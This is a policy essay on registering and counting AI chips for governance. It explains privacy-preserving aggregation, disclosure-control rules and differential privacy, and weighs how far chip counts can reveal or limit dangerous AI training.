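Regulators could require companies to disclose more in their annual reports. American airlines routinely list their aircraft by model and state how many they lease, even though this information is useful to rivals. A similar table for AI chips would help investors judge how quickly a company's equipment is aging. But it would miss private companies, and most annual reports would be out of date because the industry's stock of chips more than doubles in a year.

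### State and military holdings

Some governments publish details of sensitive machines. The United States, for example, publishes the specifications of El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 40,000 AMD accelerators that it uses for nuclear weapons research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Intelligence agencies and armed forces rarely disclose comparable details.

Stock exchange rules and cloud companies' reports don't cover chips that a government owns, and they may not fully cover chips that a company runs for a government. Amazon, for example, operates separate cloud regions for classified American government work. It could include those chips in a company-wide total, but secrecy laws might prevent it from listing the sites or customers. The chip designer's sales figures would at least include chips bought by the American military, but foreign governments have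 no such check on chips that a Chinese factory supplies to the Chinese military.

Nuclear safeguards have a procedure for this problem. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. The country must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but it doesn't have to give inspectors access to the submarine.

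A chip agreement could copy this by letting each government declare, for example, that its armed forces held 150,000 chips of named models at undisclosed addresses. The chips would count towards a national cap, and officials could subtract them when comparing supply with declarations. But nobody could verify the number by inspection, and a government could put chips it wanted to hide into the same category, so an agreement would probably need to limit the exemption.

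### Adding up numbers that stay secret

A law is enough to protect many secrets. Tax and statistical offices collect confidential figures from companies, and their staff face penalties for leaking them. Similar legal protection would probably be enough for a count of accelerators within one country. It is less promising when the authority belongs to a rival country, or when companies expect an agency to use their reports against them.

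A cryptographic method called secure aggregation lets an authority learn a total without learning any owner's number. One version uses additive secret sharing, in which each owner splits its count into random pieces that add up to it. Suppose owner A has 5 million chips, B has 3 million and C has 2 million. They count in thousands, so their secret numbers are 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000. They agree to keep only the remainder after dividing a result by 100,000, so 205,000 becomes 5,000.

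A picks two random numbers below 100,000, here 71,204 and 48,310. It then calculates a third, 85,486, so that the three add up to 205,000, which becomes 5,000 when only the last five digits are kept. A keeps the first number and sends one of the others to B and one to C. B and C do the same.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum after dropping multiples of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
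| From A | 71,204 | 48,310 | 85,486 | 5,000 |
| From B | 16,927 | 90,655 | 95,418 | 3,000 |
| From C | 38,441 | 7,268 | 56,291 | 2,000 |
| Column sum | 26,572 | 46,233 | 37,195 | 10,000 |

Each owner adds up the pieces in its own column and sends only that sum to the authority, which never sees an individual count. The three sums total 110,000, which becomes 10,000, or 10 million chips. The piece A receives from B, 16,927, is random and would be just as likely if B had 30 chips or 30 million.

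The method assumes that the owners don't pool what they know. If A and B did, they could subtract their own counts from the total and get C's, however good the cryptography. With 20 owners, 19 would have to cooperate to expose the last one this way. In this simple version, if an owner drops out halfway, the others have to start again. More elaborate versions tolerate missing participants.

Employers in Boston have used a similar technique to compare men's and women's pay without revealing their payrolls to the researchers. Adding up chip counts is no harder computationally. The owners would first have to agree on which chips to include, who counts as holding them and what date to use, because nobody could correct inconsistent entries afterwards.

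### When the total gives an owner away

When a few owners hold most of the chips, they can use a published total to estimate each other's holdings. If the total is 10 million and owner A has 5 million, A knows that no other owner has more than 5 million. Owner B, with 3 million, knows that A has at most 7 million. If B also knows from satellite images that owner C has about 2 million, it can work out that A has about 5 million.

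Statistical offices face the same problem when one company dominates an industry. They commonly refuse to publish a figure based on fewer than three companies, because with two, each could subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. Many also apply a dominance rule, which blocks publication if the n largest companies make up more than k percent of the total. Since A and B together have 80% of the chips, a rule with n = 2 would block the figure at k = 75 but allow it at k = 85.

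The p-percent rule instead measures how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest. A total is unsafe if

total − largest − second-largest < p% × largest

In the example, the left side is 2 million, or 40% of A's holding, so the total is safe if p is 10. If C had only 400,000 chips, the total would be 8.4 million. B could subtract its own 3 million to get 5.4 million, which is 8% above A's true count, so the rule would block publication. Offices often keep the values of p and k secret because knowing them would help someone work out a hidden figure.

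A world total would probably pass these tests, because Google, the largest owner, has only about a quarter of the computing power. A breakdown by chip model would often fail. Google owned essentially all TPUs through 2025, so a TPU total would disclose Google's own count. Combining TPUs with Amazon's Trainium chips wouldn't help, because Google and Amazon could each subtract their own chips to find the other's count. An authority therefore has the most reason to withhold the model-by-model list, even though that detail is what makes a declaration so useful to it.

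If the authority withheld only the TPU total but published the overall total and the total for every other model, anyone could find the missing number by subtraction. To prevent this, it would have to withhold at least one more figure or merge several models into a larger group. It could also ask Google for permission to publish the TPU total.

### Noise for repeated counts

Publishing totals regularly can also reveal one company's additions. If the total rose by 50,000 chips in a month when only one owner opened a data center, its rivals would know roughly how many it had installed. Both totals could pass a dominance rule, even though the difference between them comes from a single company.

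Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each published figure. The noise has to be large enough that the figure would be almost as likely if one delivery had never happened. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes small errors more likely than large ones. Its average size is

average noise = Δ ÷ b

where Δ is the largest delivery the authority wants to hide, and b is the privacy budget. A smaller budget gives more protection. With b = 1, no published figure is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the delivery as without it. Hiding a delivery of 50,000 chips would take an average error of 50,000, or 0.5% of a total of 10 million, which is acceptable for most purposes.

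Hiding an owner's entire stock, so that readers couldn't tell whether A had 5 million chips or none, would require an average error of 5 million, half the total. Differential privacy works best when many people or companies each contribute a little, as in a population census. It can protect deliveries of AI chips, but it can't hide that a very large owner exists.

Repeated publication uses up the privacy budget, because a chip is counted in every total from its arrival until it leaves. Someone who compared 16 quarterly totals could average out much of the noise. To keep an overall budget of 1, the authority would have to allocate 1/16 to each total, and the average error would be 800,000 chips.

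The authority can do better by adding noise to each quarter's change and publishing the running sum. Each delivery affects only one noisy change, so each change can have the full privacy budget. The errors partly cancel, and after 16 quarters the typical error in the total would be about 225,000. The authority could keep exact counts for its own use, but publishing an exact total to clear the accumulated noise would give up some of the protection.

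Adding noise would be a poor choice where a legal limit is low. An average error of 50,000 chips is about 66 times the number of H100s that the BIS remote-access rule allows. Noise would also cause disputes near a treaty cap, since a country could blame it for an apparent breach.

### Auditing numbers that nobody can see

Secure aggregation makes false reports harder to catch. If A entered 4 million instead of 5 million, the authority would see a total of 9 million and have no individual figure to compare with sales records or a power bill. An owner could also enter a negative number to offset another owner's chips in the total.

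Cryptographic commitments can restore part of the check. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it hides a number but prevents the owner from changing it later. In one widely used version, the Pedersen commitment, an owner with count x picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are fixed public values, and the multiplication follows special rules that make it impractical to work back from C to a different x. When the authority multiplies all the owners' commitments together, the exponents add up, so the product is a commitment to the total count. The owners can reveal the sum of their random numbers by secure aggregation too. The authority can then check that the announced 10 million matches the envelopes without opening any of them. An additional proof can show that each count is between zero and some plausible maximum, which rules out negative entries.

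The sealed count could still be false, so inspectors need a way to check part of it. An owner could commit to its full list of serial numbers and addresses by arranging the entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short code. To prove that an entry was on a list of a million chips, the owner would reveal that entry and about 20 other codes from the tree. Inspectors could then look for a random sample of the listed chips without seeing the rest of the list. The owner would also have to prove separately that the length of the list matches the count it entered in the total.

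To find undeclared chips, inspectors would still have to compare declarations with outside evidence, and that works better when they know which owner declared what. One compromise would hide counts from the public and other owners but let a small team of auditors open any commitment that looked suspicious.

Tracing transfers of chips is the hardest task to reconcile with secrecy. A transfer does not change a correct total, so an official looking for diverted chips would need both the buyer and the seller to open their records of each sale.

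## Whether a count of chips helps to govern AI

Owners would have to give up some secrets for a count, and governments would have to pay for auditors and inspectors. Whether the result is worth the trouble depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The AI activities that worry governments need many chips.
2. Holdings indicate who could carry out those activities.
3. An authority can count the chips accurately enough.
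4. The authority can act on what it learns.

The argument can hold for one activity, such as training a leading model, but not for another, such as running a stolen copy of it.

### Whether dangerous AI needs many chips

Training a leading model still takes many chips. The computing used for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

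*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models what would happen if growth in computing power slowed. In its model, if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. The paper tests the model by comparing larger and smaller AI models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The comparison supports a link between computing power and ability, but it can't show how a slowdown would affect research.

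The main objection to relying on a chip count is that developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and depends partly on subjective weights.

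The choice of estimate greatly affects a count. An H100 running at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 19,500 H100s for that long. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to match the resulting model later.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
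| 3-fold | 19,500 | 6,500 | 2,200 |
| 10-fold | 19,500 | 1,950 | 195 |
| 60-fold | 19,500 | 325 | 5 |

After two years at the lowest rate, a register of owners with more than 1,000 chips would still include everyone who could repeat the run. At the highest rate, a single eight-chip server would be enough to repeat it.

Some capable models already need far fewer chips to train than the largest ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24, and they describe both models as near the frontier in 2025. On the same assumptions, 100 days of training would be enough for DeepSeek-R1 with 780 H100s and for gpt-oss-120b with 975.

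One reply is that new methods help large owners more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained much less. In its experiments, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

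Small owners may also have trouble discovering such methods. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the most important past advances took a lot of computing to develop and validate. However, a small owner can use methods that others have discovered. It can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of its training cost. A count is therefore more useful for identifying who could reach a new level of ability first than who could reach it a year or two later.

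Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a leading model might need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run. Once someone has released or stolen the model, a register of large owners can't show who has a copy. The register could still help find anyone running thousands of copies at once, because that takes many chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models, for example for military use, could be dangerous even with little computing power, and that governments would need other tools for them.

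### Training spread over many places

Splitting a training run among many sites could hide it from a register. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, where the work runs on several clusters, from decentralised training, where a community of contributors pools its machines. People often confuse the two in policy debates.

Counting chips by owner remains nearly as useful when one company spreads a training run across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. A company that could build those sites would be near the top of any list of chip owners.

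Decentralised training is harder to detect, because every participant could be below the reporting threshold. By December 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). They had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the projects can gather enough chips this decade. Splitting the work also makes training less efficient, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as many operations as a single site.

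A decentralised training run could exceed the compute limit in a strict treaty long before it matched the largest companies' runs. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, or 20 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of small contributors could train capable models if developers can split training into pieces that suit consumer hardware.

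The most sweeping criticism comes from Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes as calling AI compute "just distributed computing". He argues that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper also warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. Mueller's objection would be decisive if pooled machines could train leading models, but the thousandfold gap suggests they were far from able to do so in late 2025. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant even if decentralised training spreads.

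### Owners and users

The second premise is weaker than the first, because a company can use chips without holding any. National Law Review describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips rented them in Southeast Asia. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies (ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*). Many American startups and universities also rent chips from a few very large companies because they can't afford their own, according to American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*.

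An authority can deal with renting by recording customers as well as owners. The BIS remote-access rule already covers who receives the computing power, but identifying customers doesn't show what they use it for. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the rule exempts qualifying commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, but not systems that include generative models.

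Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend videos. If it qualifies for the exemption, the data center needs no licence under this part of the rule. If the company switches the same chips to training a chatbot, it is using more than six times the computing power the rule allows without a licence. The chips, owner, address and user stay the same, so no count would reveal the change.

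Sastry and colleagues list a registry alongside reports on training runs and monitoring of what chips are doing, and never proposed relying on it alone. A list of holdings narrows down whom to ask, and it can rule out a company that neither owns nor rents enough chips for a given project.

Barnett proposes that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access, so that most chips stay in large data centers. This would make the chips easier to find, but more users would hold no chips themselves, so the authority would depend even more on cloud companies' customer records.

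### The chips that are missing from the count

A count of chips can be off by about 20% and still be useful for planning electricity supply, or by a third and still help to recognise a very large cluster on the ground. Other uses need more accuracy. To reveal 100,000 hidden chips in China's total, the count has to be right to within a percent or two. To check a treaty cap, its error has to be smaller than the smallest breach a rival fears. Detecting diversion, or telling whether an owner close to a legal threshold has crossed it, requires an exact count.

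The AI Diffusion Rule capped the installed base of most countries at roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Outside estimates would have been too rough to enforce this cap, so officials would have needed records from sellers or owners.

Barnett objects that the number of untracked chips can matter more than their share of the total. A 99% complete census would miss 200,000 chips. If those chips matched H100s and worked together at 30% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in ten days. Satellite images would probably reveal them at a single site, but might not if they were spread across a hundred sites of 2,000 chips each.

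The third premise therefore holds for rules about the largest projects, especially if inspectors can check declarations. It probably doesn't hold for a ban on small clusters, because nobody can say how many a search has missed.

### Whether an authority could act

An authority may know how many chips a company has but lack the power to act on that knowledge. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis concluded that a US president could order BIS to create a chip registry, but would need Congress to increase the agency's funding. The group considered BIS severely underfunded. To make foreign companies report sales among themselves, the United States would have to greatly expand its foreign direct product rules, which apply American controls to some goods made abroad. Companies that refused could lose access to American chips.

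BIS may also lack the authority to act on what a count shows about rented capacity. According to National Law Review, BIS maintains that an October 2023 rule already prohibited supplying Chinese companies with computing power from chips in other countries. WilmerHale quotes earlier advice from the agency that says the opposite. If a court sided with that advice, BIS might know exactly how much capacity a Malaysian data center rented to a Chinese company and be unable to stop the rental.

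Governments have even less power over chips outside their jurisdiction. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from further developing advanced AI. Barnett writes that countries might refuse inspections, keep chips at military sites or stockpile them before a ban. Acting only at home would achieve little, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone stopped developing AI.

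Barnett proposes tracking chips before governments decide whether to restrict AI. Nobody knows how widely chips can spread before control becomes impossible, and scattered chips are hard to gather again. An early register would cost fairly little and preserve the option of restricting AI. This is a good reason to start soon, but it doesn't solve the problem of countries that refuse to take part. For now, the fourth premise holds best for companies that still need to buy American chips, and worst for states that make their own.

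### Objections to keeping a list

Sastry and colleagues include economic harm among the risks of badly designed rules, and the cost of paperwork would be proportionally highest for small owners. If reporting took 333 hours a year, the average in BIS's estimate for its 2024 proposal, and staff cost $100 an hour, an owner would spend $33,300 a year. That is almost 7% of the price of 16 H100s but only about 0.1% of the price of 1,000.

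Supporters of registries would mostly exempt small owners. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably not prevent oversight of the most powerful models, and that a registry could leave out consumer GPUs. Convergence Analysis expects little effect on innovation, since a registry by itself restricts nothing. But an exemption may be hard to keep if the authority has to lower its threshold as methods improve.

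A foreign intelligence service that obtained a central list of chips would learn how much computing power a country has, and a saboteur would learn where the chips are. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries this risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that strategic and commercial information could leak, and they recommend technologies that protect privacy. Secure aggregation and sealed declarations could keep some of the data out of a central database.

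Barnett suggests that the United States and China could build trust by telling each other where their major AI data centers are. Satellite images already reveal many of the largest sites. The new information in a stolen register would mainly be about small sites, exact chip models and military machines, so it would be sensible to keep those records separate from the rest.

**Surveillance.** The Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes resistance to the act from people worried about feasibility, global trust and institutional overreach. Convergence Analysis expects American allies to object to worldwide reporting for similar reasons. Sastry and colleagues also list threats to personal privacy, and would limit controls to industrial-scale computing and add legal safeguards.

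An inventory of a company's chips reveals almost nothing about individuals. The names of cloud customers reveal more, and monitoring what they run reveals the most. An authority would need both kinds of record to make up for the weakness of the second premise, so making the register more useful also strengthens the objection.

Critics and supporters largely agree that a register would make later restrictions easier. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that a register would make it more feasible to limit an organization's computing power. Barnett presents this as an advantage, because governments need much the same system to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty creates some risk of authoritarian control, though they consider the risk smaller than on the present course.

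Sastry and colleagues propose periodically reviewing which technologies are controlled, and using such controls only where acting after the harm would be too late. A law could also make the register expire unless legislators renewed it. Neither safeguard would stop a government determined to misuse the data. The weight this objection deserves depends mainly on how much people trust the authority and how dangerous they think AI is.

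### What a count can show by itself

Without any evidence of how an owner uses its chips, a count can put a ceiling on what the owner could train in a given time:

largest possible run = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Take an owner with 5,000 H100s and no access to other chips. Each performs at most 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. Even at full speed throughout, the owner could perform only

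5,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.5 × 10^25 operations

At a more realistic 30% of peak speed, the total is about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The owner therefore could not have completed a run of 10^26 operations in that time, since it would take 390 days. But the owner could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about four days, so the count could not show that the owner had stayed under that limit.

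Estimating the ceiling doesn't require a very precise count. If the owner had 5,500 chips instead of 5,000, the ceiling would rise by 10%, whereas running the chips at full speed instead of 30% more than triples the number of operations. Rented chips are a bigger problem, since another 5,000 would double the ceiling. H100-equivalents ignore 4-bit speed, so a ceiling based on them would also be too low for a developer who managed to train a model on B300s with 4-bit numbers. The ceiling is measured in operations, so an owner could train a better model within it as methods improve.

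A count can also show whether a country has declared more chips than a treaty allows, or whether a company's holdings have suddenly grown. It can't show whether the 5,000 H100s were training a model, answering users' questions or standing idle. To enforce a limit on training, an authority would need logs, inspections of the work or devices that report what a chip is doing. Barnett wants such devices to distinguish training from other uses, but notes that the existing prototypes and demonstrations need further development before they can withstand attacks by states.

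Barnett suggests that if countries didn't trust the monitoring, they could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The inspectors would need to know only where the chips were and that they had no power. Switching them off would stop all their work, including the harmless work.
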